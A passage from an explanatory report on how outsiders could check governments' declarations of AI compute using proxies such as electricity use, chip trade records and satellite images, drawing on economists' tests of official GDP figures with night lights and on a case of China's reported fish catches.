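# Verifying government claims about AI compute with independent proxy data

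## What governments would declare and what outsiders can check

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips specialized for artificial intelligence. Developers need it to train and run AI models, so a country's stock of it roughly limits how much AI work can happen there. Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor this work, and most of the proposals depend on declarations, which are official statements by governments of how much AI compute their countries hold. A declaration may give a national total, a list of sites or a breakdown by type of chip.

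A government may misstate its AI compute, by accident or on purpose, so other governments will want a way to check its declaration. Arms control has long faced the same problem. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each other inventories of their capital ships. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons and promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and other methods that work without the inspected country's permission. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both treaties as precedents for a draft agreement on AI.

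Much of the outside evidence about AI compute would come from proxies. A proxy is a quantity that rises and falls with the declared one and that someone other than the declaring government measures. Examples include a data center's electricity use, the number of chips that factories ship and customs offices record, and the size of the buildings and cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

### Chips, operations and power

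An AI chip is a processor built to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, with a lot of fast memory next to it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft sets its thresholds by computing capacity so that little depends on what a chip is called.

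Two different quantities go by almost the same abbreviation. Operations per second (FLOP/s, where FLOP stands for floating-point operations) measure how fast hardware can work. Total operations (FLOP) measure how much work a job took. Nvidia's H100, a data center chip that the company launched in 2022, can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and sixteen of them can do about 1.6 × 10^16. The step from speed to work done is a multiplication:

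total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the theoretical speed that a job achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, and they also assume 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 runs twice as fast, so the two adjustments cancel. Sixteen H100s then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, the level above which the draft would require approval and monitoring of a training run. They need two years to reach 10^24, above which the draft would ban it. Larger clusters get there much faster:

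| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A declaration of AI compute covers how fast chips can perform operations, while a training limit caps the total number of operations. Someone with a modest stock of chips can exceed a training limit by running them for long enough, so the draft calls for reports on clusters that a large company would consider trivial.

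Countries own a mixture of chips, so a national total needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s that would match the performance of a given set of chips. It is the sum of each chip's speed divided by the H100's speed. Nvidia's older A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which makes it 0.32 H100e. A site with 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s therefore has about 13,200 H100e.

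Declared speeds have to refer to the same number format. A government with 1,000 H100s could declare 10^18 operations per second or twice that, depending on whether it quoted the 16-bit or the 8-bit figure. China already publishes national totals in operations per second, so the choice of format matters in practice. Operations per second also don't measure memory or the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues accept that omission because they think speed matters most, though their reporting threshold has a separate limit on memory.

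A data center's IT power is the power its computing equipment draws. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server's other processors, memory and networking brings that to roughly 1.2 kilowatts, so 10,000 H100s have an IT power of about 12 megawatts. The site also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in its power supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power, so at a PUE of 1.25 this site would draw about 15 megawatts.

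An outsider has to run this calculation backwards, from 15 megawatts to 10,000 chips, usually without knowing the PUE. At a PUE of 1.5, 15 megawatts would support only about 8,300 H100s, and at 1.1, about 11,400. The age of the chips can matter more. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance per watt of leading AI systems has risen by a factor of 1.34 a year, so a megawatt of new equipment provides about 1.8 times the compute of a megawatt bought two years earlier. Still, the method gives a chip count of the right scale when the type of chip is known. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, required about 300 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including overhead, that is enough for 200,000 chips, about the number Colossus held.

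### Four claims inside one declaration

Suppose a government declares 400,000 H100e in six data centers, and says that these chips only run existing models and train no new ones, and that the country has no other large collection of AI chips. This declaration contains four claims, and outside data can test some of them much better than others.

Proxies work best for checking the amount of installed compute. Trade and production records show roughly how many chips could have reached the country, and electricity data show roughly how many could be running. Chip companies mostly do not publish unit sales, so Epoch AI has to estimate Nvidia's and AMD's from revenue, "often with significant uncertainty." This evidence is therefore far more likely to expose a government that declared 400,000 H100e and held 800,000 than one that declared the same number and held 440,000.

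Satellite images can confirm that there is a large data center at a declared address, with a substation and cooling plant big enough for the declared load. They cannot show which chips are inside, and a data center full of ordinary cloud servers may look much like one full of AI chips from above. Confirming the chip types, let alone the serial numbers, requires an inspector or a device on the chip.

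Outsiders mostly cannot check how the chips are used. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, conclude that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of each other's computing. They write that unilateral methods can reveal the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as its investments in compute and power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that it would be difficult to tell one kind of AI work from another by power consumption if a state were trying to disguise it. Even a power meter inside the building may therefore not be enough. Proxy data should be more useful for checking a claim that a site is switched off, since the power draw of 100,000 idle chips differs from that of 100,000 busy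 ones by tens of megawatts.

The last claim is that nothing exists outside the declared sites. Harack and colleagues list the lopsided burden of proof for negative claims like this among the basic difficulties of AI verification. A search may find no hidden facility because it covered the wrong places. Proxy data can test a weaker claim, that the amount of undeclared compute is below some limit. If trade and production records imply that the country has between 380,000 and 460,000 H100e, and the six sites really hold 400,000, then the government could be hiding at most 60,000. That upper bound is only as reliable as the records behind it.

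*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates checking declared uses of compute from searching for undeclared ones, which could be unreported work at known data centers or work at hidden ones. A proxy can confirm the size of a known site without showing what the site is used for, so a government could pass every check of its declared compute total and still break an agreement about training.

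### What the proposals would have states declare

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the most exact reporting requirements. It is meant to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities until developers can build it safely. Its central requirement is that each country submit a register of every "covered chip cluster" within 120 days of the agreement's start. A covered chip cluster is a set of more than 16 H100e that share a site or a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the threshold by accident. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and the connections between chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the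 register until inspectors certified their destruction.

This register omits clusters below the threshold, so its total will fall somewhat short of a country's real stock even if every entry is honest. Trade records, by contrast, also cover chips that end up in small clusters. Declarations also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A country growing at that pace would add a third to its stock in 90 days, and a year-old declaration would cover only 30 percent of its current stock. An outsider who compares this month's satellite image with last year's declaration will therefore find a gap even if the declaration was accurate when it was made.

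The register belongs to the final stage of a longer process. In the earlier stages proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would first make limited declarations, then exchange confidential annual disclosures that include the locations and capacities of their data centers. Other countries could voluntarily declare how many data centers they have above an agreed size. Independent researchers would not see the confidential disclosures, so they could not check them even if their satellite images were good enough.

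Earlier work is less specific about what a state would declare, and it disagrees about what to count. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask how to detect violations. They list ten methods, five of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They assume that states make declarations but don't specify their form. They suggest, for example, that customs data could reveal a surge in chip imports far beyond the known needs of a region's declared facilities. To illustrate energy monitoring, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. They warn that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations.

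Scher and Thiergart would rely more on counting chips than on finding data centers. Countries would report their chips, inspectors would visit and count them, and cameras or devices on the chips would then show that the chips had not been moved. They prefer this approach because covert data centers may be hard to detect, developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch. If they are right, production and trade records deserve more trust than satellite images as a check on national totals.

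Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues, focus mainly on the third claim, use. Baker and colleagues treat a declaration mainly as a record of which models, data and code ran on large clusters, preferably in a form that keeps the contents secret. They describe six ways of checking it, ranging from security features in chips to interviews with staff. They list satellite images and open-source information separately, among "less robust mechanisms" that could serve as supplements. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort, with special hardware in data centers and a jointly trusted facility for sensitive checks. Neither report focuses on a national compute total, but both approaches need one, because an exact account of what the known chips did is of little use if many more chips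 are somewhere else.

The most ambitious of these plans is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A contributor summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", that each side's auditors could inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly because most AI data centers are so large and partly by using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That would leave 150,000 of every 10 million H100e untracked.

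The scenario's supporters call the arrangement "trustless", meaning that it would hold even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations of compute, along with the inspectors and the monitoring hardware. How far this objection applies to the baselines depends on whether the declaring country controls the records used to check them. Beijing doesn't control Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records, so Washington can use them to test a Chinese declaration. But those records are little help in counting chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces. Nvidia is an American company, so Beijing would have to use Taiwanese production data or its own satellites to test an American declaration.

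### Reporting rules in December 2026

No international agreement in force obliges a government to declare its national AI compute. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that there was no political will for an agreement like the one they proposed. Existing reporting duties fall on companies and other operators.

The European Union comes closest to a systematic count of facilities. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a follow-up regulation of 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report to a European database every year. They report data including IT power, energy consumption, floor area and water use, and the database yields a PUE for each site. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, 500 kilowatts corresponds to about 400 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to include any sizable AI cluster. But the rules are meant to save energy, and operators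 do not report how many AI chips they have. The public sees mostly aggregated figures, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. A verifier could compare the database's power figures with a government's declaration, but the figures are only partly independent because they come from operators' own reports to European authorities.

The United States came close to adopting a reporting rule for AI compute itself. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report the location and total computing power of any very large computing cluster to the federal government. The provisional threshold was 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed or half as many at 8-bit speed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it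 had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, discussion in Washington has focused more on other countries' chips. A Fudan University analysis notes that two bills from May 2025, both titled the Chip Security Act, would require export-controlled chips to carry a mechanism for verifying their location. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute abroad. Neither proposal would produce a figure for total AI compute in the United States.

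Other duties concern what developers do with their compute. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on the capacities of their own AI systems, and that these reports do not replace outside verification. The reports cover companies' models, and adding them up would not give a country's stock of chips, because one company may rent compute in several countries and one data center may serve hundreds of customers.

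In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research on more capable AI, safety research and service to customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. These reports would cover how each company uses its compute, whereas a government's declaration covers how much compute exists in a territory. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as reported, and that the company has no compute they cannot see. For the first task they would need access to the company's systems, and electricity bills or satellite images would be of little help. The second task is a company-level version of finding undeclared sites, so auditors could use the same outside records of chips and power.

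## How economists test official growth figures with night lights and electricity

Economists have worked out ways to test official statistics, mostly figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. They usually start by estimating how a proxy moves with the official figure in countries or years where they trust the reporting. They then check whether the official figure elsewhere is systematically higher or lower than they would expect from the proxy.

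Official growth can differ from the growth a proxy implies even when a government reports honestly. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, mention Jamaica, whose official growth averaged 0.3 percent a year in the 1990s while its electricity consumption implied growth 2.7 percentage points higher. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which made the comparison, attributed the difference to growth in the informal economy, which official figures tend to miss. Proxies are also noisy, so any country will show gaps in some years by chance. Economists who want to detect exaggeration therefore look for patterns, such as gaps that widen when a government has more to gain from reporting high growth.

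### Night lights as a measure of growth

Henderson and his co-authors wanted to improve very poor statistics more than to expose false ones. Between the 2002 and 2006 editions of the Penn World Table, a standard compilation of countries' incomes, the estimate of a country's average annual growth from 1970 to 1999 typically changed by about 1.1 percentage points. Average growth over that period was only 1.56 percent a year. With official data this weak, even an inaccurate second measure could help, as long as its errors were unrelated to those in the official data.

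The second measure was the light that US Air Force weather satellites record at night. The satellites pass over almost every place on Earth each evening between 8:30 and 10:00 local time. The Air Force designed their sensors to pick out clouds in moonlight, but they also record the lights of towns. American government scientists discard nights with a bright moon, cloud, northern lights or forest fires, and average the rest into one image a year. Each pixel covers less than a square kilometer and has a whole-number brightness from 0 (dark) to 63 (the maximum). The images can reflect quite local events. After the discovery of sapphires and rubies at Ilakaka in Madagascar, the town's lights spread and brightened between 1998 and 2003, while the lights of nearby Ihosy did not grow and may have shrunk.

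The model is short. Let y be the true growth of a country's GDP, z the growth that its government reports and x the growth of its lights:

z = y + error in the official data

x = βy + error in the lights

Here β is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity (light) that goes with a one percent change in another (income). Nobody observes y, so Henderson and colleagues related the two observable quantities to each other:

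ln(GDP) = ψ × ln(lights) + country effect + year effect + error

Because of the logarithms, ψ is also an elasticity, here of reported GDP with respect to lights. The country effect removes a country's permanent characteristics, such as its latitude or how much activity takes place after dark. The year effect removes anything that affects all countries at once, such as a world recession or a new satellite. The regression then uses the remaining variation to test whether countries whose lights grew unusually fast also reported unusually fast GDP growth.

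They did. Across 188 countries from 1992 to 2008, ψ was 0.277 with a standard error of 0.031, so 10 percent more light went with a little under 3 percent more reported GDP. It would be a mistake to conclude that lights grow three or four times as fast as economies. Henderson and his co-authors estimate that β is just over one, which means that light and income grow at about the same rate. The coefficient ψ is much smaller because lights are a noisy measure, and noise in the explanatory variable of a regression pulls its coefficient toward zero. In their model the two elasticities are related as follows:

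ψ = (1/β) × share of the variation in lights growth that reflects true growth

With β near 1 and ψ near 0.3, that share is only about 30 percent. Lights are therefore a poor guide to one country's growth in a single year. They are a better guide to average growth across many countries or over long periods. This will make it difficult to apply the same regression to AI compute, since a few countries hold most of it.

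Random errors in official GDP figures, by contrast, do not bias ψ, however large they are, as long as they are unrelated to the errors in lights. Economists can therefore estimate the relationship from GDP data they do not fully trust. Exaggeration in proportion to growth, however, does change ψ. If every government multiplied its true growth rate by 1.2, ψ would also be 1.2 times as large. If only some governments did so, ψ would be larger in their countries than elsewhere, and later studies of manipulation use this difference.

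Electricity consumption predicts GDP about as well as lights do. In the 128 countries with data on both, the elasticity of reported GDP was 0.283 with respect to electricity and 0.282 with respect to lights. When Henderson and colleagues put both into one regression, each kept part of its effect (0.201 for electricity and 0.166 for lights), but together they explained only slightly more than either did alone. Some overlap is expected because most of the light that satellites record is electric. Data on lights are more widely available, covering nearly the whole inhabited world, whereas electricity data existed for only 61 percent of the country-years in the sample. They are also more independent of the government being checked, because they come from a foreign satellite, while electricity figures generally come from the country's own utilities and ministries.

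For countries with very weak statistical offices, Henderson and his co-authors then combined the two sources:

best estimate of growth = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from lights

The weight λ depends on how accurate the official data are. For the countries with the weakest data it was roughly one half, and the combined estimates differed from official growth by up to three percentage points a year. In Myanmar, official GDP grew much faster than the lights. Henderson and his co-authors remarked that the regime might have been willing to exaggerate, but they did not pursue this.

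### How Martinez estimates exaggeration

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, studied countries worldwide and found that autocracies overstate their yearly growth rate by about 35 percent, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 5 percent would report 6.75 percent. After ten years at those rates, its economy would have grown by 63 percent, but its official statistics would show 92 percent.

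The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. It combines the satellite images with GDP figures that the World Bank collects from national statistical offices. Martinez measures political regime with an index from Freedom House, an American organization that scores civil liberties and political rights every year. On his scale, the freest countries score 0 and the least free score 6.

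A simple test would check whether autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same growth in lights. This test can mislead because some industries produce more light than others. Henderson and his co-authors point out that an extra million dollars of steel produces more visible light than an extra million dollars of software. If autocracies specialized in dim industries, they would report more growth per unit of light even if their figures were honest. The test's results are also unstable. An earlier study by Magee and Doces, which compared yearly changes, found that autocracies overstated growth by about one percent. When Martinez ran a version with country effects, autocracies reported less growth than their lights predicted.

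Martinez therefore looks at the slope, that is, at how much reported growth each additional percent of light brings:

ln(GDP) = φ0 ln(lights) + φ1 A + φ2 A² + φ3 [ln(lights) × A] + country effect + year effect + error

A is the autocracy score. The coefficient φ0 is the elasticity of reported GDP with respect to lights in the freest countries, and φ3 is the amount by which that elasticity rises with each point on the scale. The terms with A alone absorb constant differences between regimes, including the dim-industries problem in its simple form. Now suppose that a government multiplies its growth by 1 + σ for each point of autocracy. (A 20 percent exaggeration would turn true growth of 1 percent into 1.2 and true growth of 10 percent into 12.) Each percent of growth in lights then brings proportionally more reported growth, and the rate of exaggeration per point is a simple ratio:

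σ = φ3 / φ0

The working paper behind the article, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), gives numbers for each step, using data through 2008. Its estimates of φ0 and φ3 are 0.238 and 0.012, which give a σ of about 0.05. The least free countries score six points above the freest, so their elasticity is about 0.31 instead of 0.24, and their reported growth is about 1.3 times their true growth. The 35 percent figure comes from the published article, which uses five more years of data.

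This estimate is relative to the freest democracies. If they exaggerate too, the true figure for autocracies is higher. The method also cannot detect a constant exaggeration. If a government added exactly one point to its growth rate every year, the slope would not change. The addition would end up in the terms with A alone, where nobody can separate it from real differences between economies.

The exaggeration also varies widely among countries, and most of it comes from the harshest regimes. When Martinez sorted countries into Freedom House's three broad classes, the "not free" ones exaggerated by 11 percent on average, and the "partly free" ones were statistically indistinguishable from the free. With each Freedom House score estimated separately, the countries with the least free score exaggerated by 39 percent.

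### Exaggeration or a different kind of growth

The hardest objection is a subtler version of the one about steel and software. As autocracies grow, their economies may change differently from those of growing democracies, for example by shifting faster into activities that produce little light. This would make the slope steeper even if every statistician were honest. Martinez therefore controlled for the mix of industries, the composition of GDP, urbanization, access to electricity and the concentration of activity in a few places, and the result held. It also held with controls for initial income and the World Bank's rating of each country's statistical capacity, so it does not simply reflect weak statistical offices in poor countries.

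The satellites also introduce errors because their sensors age, replacements differ in sensitivity, and the Air Force changed the sensors' amplification without recording the settings. Year effects correct for any change that shifts all countries' readings by the same proportion. They do not fully correct for the ceiling of 63, because a more sensitive satellite can raise the reading for a small town but not for a bright city center already at the ceiling. The ceiling affects only 0.1 percent of pixels worldwide, and Martinez reports that allowing for it and for satellite changes does not affect the main finding.

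Controls can't rule out a factor that nobody thought of, so the evidence about motive and opportunity carries more weight. In the working paper, the excess elasticity of autocracies is larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. It also depends on eligibility for foreign aid. The World Bank gives grants and cheap loans to countries whose income per person is below a threshold, so a government that still qualifies has a reason not to exaggerate its income. Among countries that started out eligible, the excess appears only after they cross the threshold and lose access. That timing would be unlikely if the excess came from a real difference in how autocracies grow.

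Martinez also split GDP into its parts. In autocracies, the excess appears in investment and government spending, for which the government itself supplies most of the numbers. It does not appear in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys can partly check. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez explains this pattern as autocratic governments avoiding exaggeration where third parties could catch it. The finding fits that explanation well, but autocracies may also invest in different things from democracies, so a difference in elasticity without manipulation is more plausible for investment than for imports. The excess is also absent in countries that subscribe to the IMF's standard for publishing economic data. This could be because subscribing keeps governments from exaggerating, or because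 governments that exaggerate don't subscribe.

Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, accept the general approach but not the assumption that all countries of a given regime type share one elasticity. Latitude, electrification and habits of using light at night all affect how lights respond to income, and they vary widely between countries. They argue that assuming a common elasticity makes the test detect manipulation too often. When they let each country have its own elasticity, their estimates of manipulation were much lower than Martinez's. When Martinez did the same in the working paper, the excess for the least free countries fell from 39 to 22 percent and was significant only at the 10 percent level, because the estimate then depended entirely on countries whose political regime had changed during the period. The evidence for some exaggeration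 therefore looks stronger than the evidence for the 35 percent figure.

The study by Chan and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that democracies report growth honestly. In data for 132 countries, they found that when reported growth exceeded what lights predicted by one percent, the share of people intending to vote for the government rose afterward by about 0.5 percent, but only in democracies. They interpret the excess growth as manipulation that wins governments support. But a lot of real growth doesn't show up in lights, and real growth also makes governments popular, so this pattern is weaker evidence of lying than the one at the aid threshold.

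The published result has rarely been re-estimated. An automated replication titled *Martinez (2022)* ran the article's code, translated into another programming language, and came within 2 percent of the main coefficient. This makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't test the interpretation of the result.

### China's official growth and Li Keqiang's indicators

Economists have argued more about China's GDP than about any other country's. In 2007 Li Keqiang, later China's premier, was the Communist Party secretary of Liaoning province. He told the American ambassador that he preferred to judge the province's economy by electricity, rail freight and bank loans, and called the official statistics "man-made" and "for reference only", according to the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics. WikiLeaks later published the conversation, and *The Economist* created a Li Keqiang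 index from the average growth of the three indicators.

Economists doubted China's official growth figures before the index existed. In 2001 Thomas Rawski argued that China might have grown by 2 percent a year or less between 1997 and 2001, when the official rate was 7.1 percent. Others were similarly skeptical after comparing official growth with the growth of inputs such as energy, steel and cement. But a few years later Rawski co-wrote a study that found the data generally accurate.

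The argument resumed in 2015. The Chinese stock market crashed in June and the government devalued the currency in August, yet official growth slipped only from 7.2 percent at the end of 2014 to 6.8 percent a year later. Private forecasters published lower estimates. For the third quarter of 2015, when the official rate was 6.9 percent, Barclays and the consultancy Capital Economics estimated growth at between 4.8 and 5.5 percent, and Lombard Street Research estimated it at 3 percent.

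**Local accounts and tax receipts.** *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) looks for misreporting within China's own statistics. Local governments collect most of the data, and their officials win promotion partly by meeting targets for growth and investment, so the National Bureau of Statistics corrects the local numbers before it publishes national GDP. Anyone can calculate the size of the correction by comparing the sum of provincial GDPs with the national figure. Since the mid-2000s, the provincial sum has been about 5 percent higher. The whole excess is in industry on the production side and in investment on the spending side, with almost none in consumption. Martinez found a similar pattern for autocracies in general.

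The survey of large industrial firms shows how bad the raw data were. It leaves out small firms and the self-employed, so its total should be well below the output of all industry. But in 2012 and 2013, the sales in the survey implied output greater than official industrial GDP, so the Bureau must have scaled the survey figures down. After 2013, the large firms' share fell by about six percentage points, which would mean that the share of small firms and the self-employed was growing in an economy where firms had been getting larger. The Bureau publishes no firm-level data for these small producers.

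To find out whether the Bureau's correction was large enough, Chen and colleagues used receipts from the value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between their sales and their purchases from other firms. An official can add imaginary output to a survey at no cost, but imaginary tax revenue is harder to produce. Until about 2007 or 2008, tax receipts and official output agreed reasonably well. After that the local figures drifted further from reality, while the correction stayed near 5 percent. A constant correction cannot keep the growth rate right when the exaggeration beneath it is growing. Their estimate of growth from 2010 to 2016 is about 1.8 points a year below the official one, which would make the official GDP of 2016 roughly a tenth too high relative to that of 2010. (An online summary by Chen and colleagues has a slightly different figure, 1.7 points for 2008 to 2016.)

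They checked the result with a proxy regression. For the years before 2008, they estimated how each province's GDP moved with night lights, electricity consumption, rail cargo, national tax revenue, exports and imports, then used the relationship to predict GDP afterwards. This method also showed that the corrections had become too small, and the two methods largely agreed on which provinces needed the largest adjustments.

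**Trading partners' records.** In *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (2015), John Fernald and co-authors at the San Francisco Federal Reserve used other countries' recorded exports to China as an independent measure of Chinese economic activity between 2000 and 2014. The method is related to the mirror statistics that customs investigators use. They checked which Chinese series moved most closely with these exports. GDP became much more informative after 2008, but combinations of other indicators did better than GDP alone. The best combination used electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales, which included two of Li's three indicators but left out bank loans. A later version, *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019), used an index of eight indicators and again found that Chinese statistics had broadly become more reliable.

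**Li's indicators with new weights.** Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, started from the observation that nobody had justified giving Li's three indicators equal weight. They used night lights to set the weights. If the errors in lights are unrelated to the errors in the indicators, then an indicator that tracks true growth more closely should also predict lights better. They ran this regression:

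ln(lights) = b1 ln(electricity) + b2 ln(rail freight) + b3 ln(bank loans) + province effect + year effect + error

Each indicator's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of the three coefficients. The regression compares 27 provinces and groups of provinces with one another from 2004 to 2013, because national figures were unusable. Chinese lights seemed to jump in 2010, for instance, because a more sensitive satellite had gone into service, and official GDP growth and lights growth were uncorrelated at the national level over the whole period. The coefficients were 0.153 for electricity, 0.035 for freight and 0.275 for loans, which gives weights of 33, 8 and 59 percent.

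With equal weights, the Li Keqiang index implied growth of 6.3 percent for the end of 2015, slightly below the official rate of 6.6 percent (6.8 percent before conversion to the paper's logarithmic units). The new weights raised the estimate to 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.1 to 9.2. Bank lending now made up well over half of the index, and it had kept growing while rail freight collapsed in 2015 and electricity growth slowed. Adding official GDP to the regression as a fourth indicator lowered the estimate to 7.2 percent.

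Electricity is a questionable indicator in this design because a satellite that records electric light is partly measuring electricity use. The errors in the two measures may therefore be related, which the design assumes they are not, and electricity may get too much weight. Clark and colleagues tried two corrections, one of them extreme. Both shifted weight from electricity to loans, which raised the growth estimate further.

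### Why the answers differ

The studies tested different properties of the official figures and took different data as their reference:

| Study | Outside data | Reference that it trusts | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Is China Fudging its Figures?* | Trading partners' exports to China | The partners' records | GDP much more informative after 2008 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tax receipts and local indicators | Chinese GDP before 2008 | Growth in 2010–2016 about 1.8 points a year below official |
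| Clark and colleagues | Electricity, freight and loans, weighted with lights | Chinese GDP in 2005–2012 | Growth at the end of 2015 of 8.2 percent, against an official 6.6 |
| Martinez | Night lights | GDP of the freest countries | Autocracies overstate growth by about 35 percent |

Fernald and his co-authors found that Chinese GDP figures improved after 2008, while Chen and his co-authors found that they got worse. These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. The trade test measures whether reported GDP rises and falls with real activity, and the tax data test whether the reported growth rate is too high. A government that added 1.8 percentage points to its true growth rate every year would do very well on the trade test, because its figures would still follow the economy's ups and downs perfectly. Chinese statistics may well have become better at showing booms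 and slowdowns while overstating growth throughout.

Much of the disagreement between Chen's group and Clark's comes from the choice of indicators. Electricity and freight follow heavy industry. China was moving from manufacturing toward services, which need less of both, so a fall in freight overstates a slowdown in the whole economy. Bank lending can overstate growth, because it rises faster than output when companies borrow to repay old debts or to build things that nobody uses. The 59 percent weight on lending reflects how lending and lights moved together across provinces up to 2013, and the estimate for 2015 assumes that this relationship still held. In their summary, *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn’t Appear Overstated*, Clark, Dawson and colleagues (2017) treat the importance of credit as worrying in itself.

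A government can also overstate real growth without inventing any output, by understating inflation, because real growth is the growth in the money value of output minus inflation. Clark and his co-authors noticed that the provincial and national figures mostly agree before the adjustment for inflation and diverge after it. Lombard Street got its estimate of 3 percent by replacing the official price index with one that includes the prices of investment goods, imports and exports. Electricity and lights respond to physical activity, so they cannot show which price index is right.

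Martinez's working paper also reduces China's total growth over the sample period, from a factor of about 3.3 to about 2.5. But this correction is based on China's score on the autocracy scale and the average behavior of countries with similar scores. It would be the same for an equally autocratic country with the same official growth and honest statisticians, so it adds little evidence about China in particular.

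The choice of reference years probably matters most. The regression of Clark and his co-authors yields only relative weights, so they turned the weighted index into a growth rate by fitting it to official GDP for 2005 to 2012. The general level of their estimate therefore comes from the official figures it is supposed to test. The estimate can show whether growth fell by more or less after 2012 than it did in the official data, but not whether the official rate was too high all along. Chen and his co-authors trust the official figures only up to 2008 and conclude that growth from 2010 on was overstated. If they are right, Clark and his co-authors calibrated their index partly on inflated numbers, which is enough to make their 8.2 percent estimate too high.

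## Fish catches, CFC-11 and bitcoin mining: official claims checked by outside measurement

AI compute is a stock of physical machines, so cases where outsiders tested an official claim about a physical quantity may be better precedents for checking it than corrections to official GDP growth. Statisticians construct GDP, so economists who correct a growth rate rarely find out whether they were right. The physical cases include the fish that Chinese boats caught, the world's production of the banned gas CFC-11, and bitcoin mining in China after the government prohibited it.

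### China's reported fish catches

Countries report their fish catches each year to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), which publishes world totals. According to Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*, China's reported sea catch grew from 2.5 million tons in 1970 to more than 15 million in the late 1990s, nearly 20 percent of the world's total. But Chinese waters contain only 1.4 percent of the world's continental shelf, the shallow seabed over which most fishing takes place.

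Watson, Pang and Pauly (2001), in *The Marine Fisheries of China*, tested China's reported fish catches in two ways. Pang and Pauly studied how China collected its numbers. They noticed that the reported catch per unit of fishing effort had hardly changed since the early 1980s, although effort had grown two- to sixfold. When more boats hunt the same fish, each boat should catch less, and China's own records had shown this decline in the 1960s. Pang and Pauly concluded that local officials, whose careers depended partly on production figures, had reported whatever was convenient.

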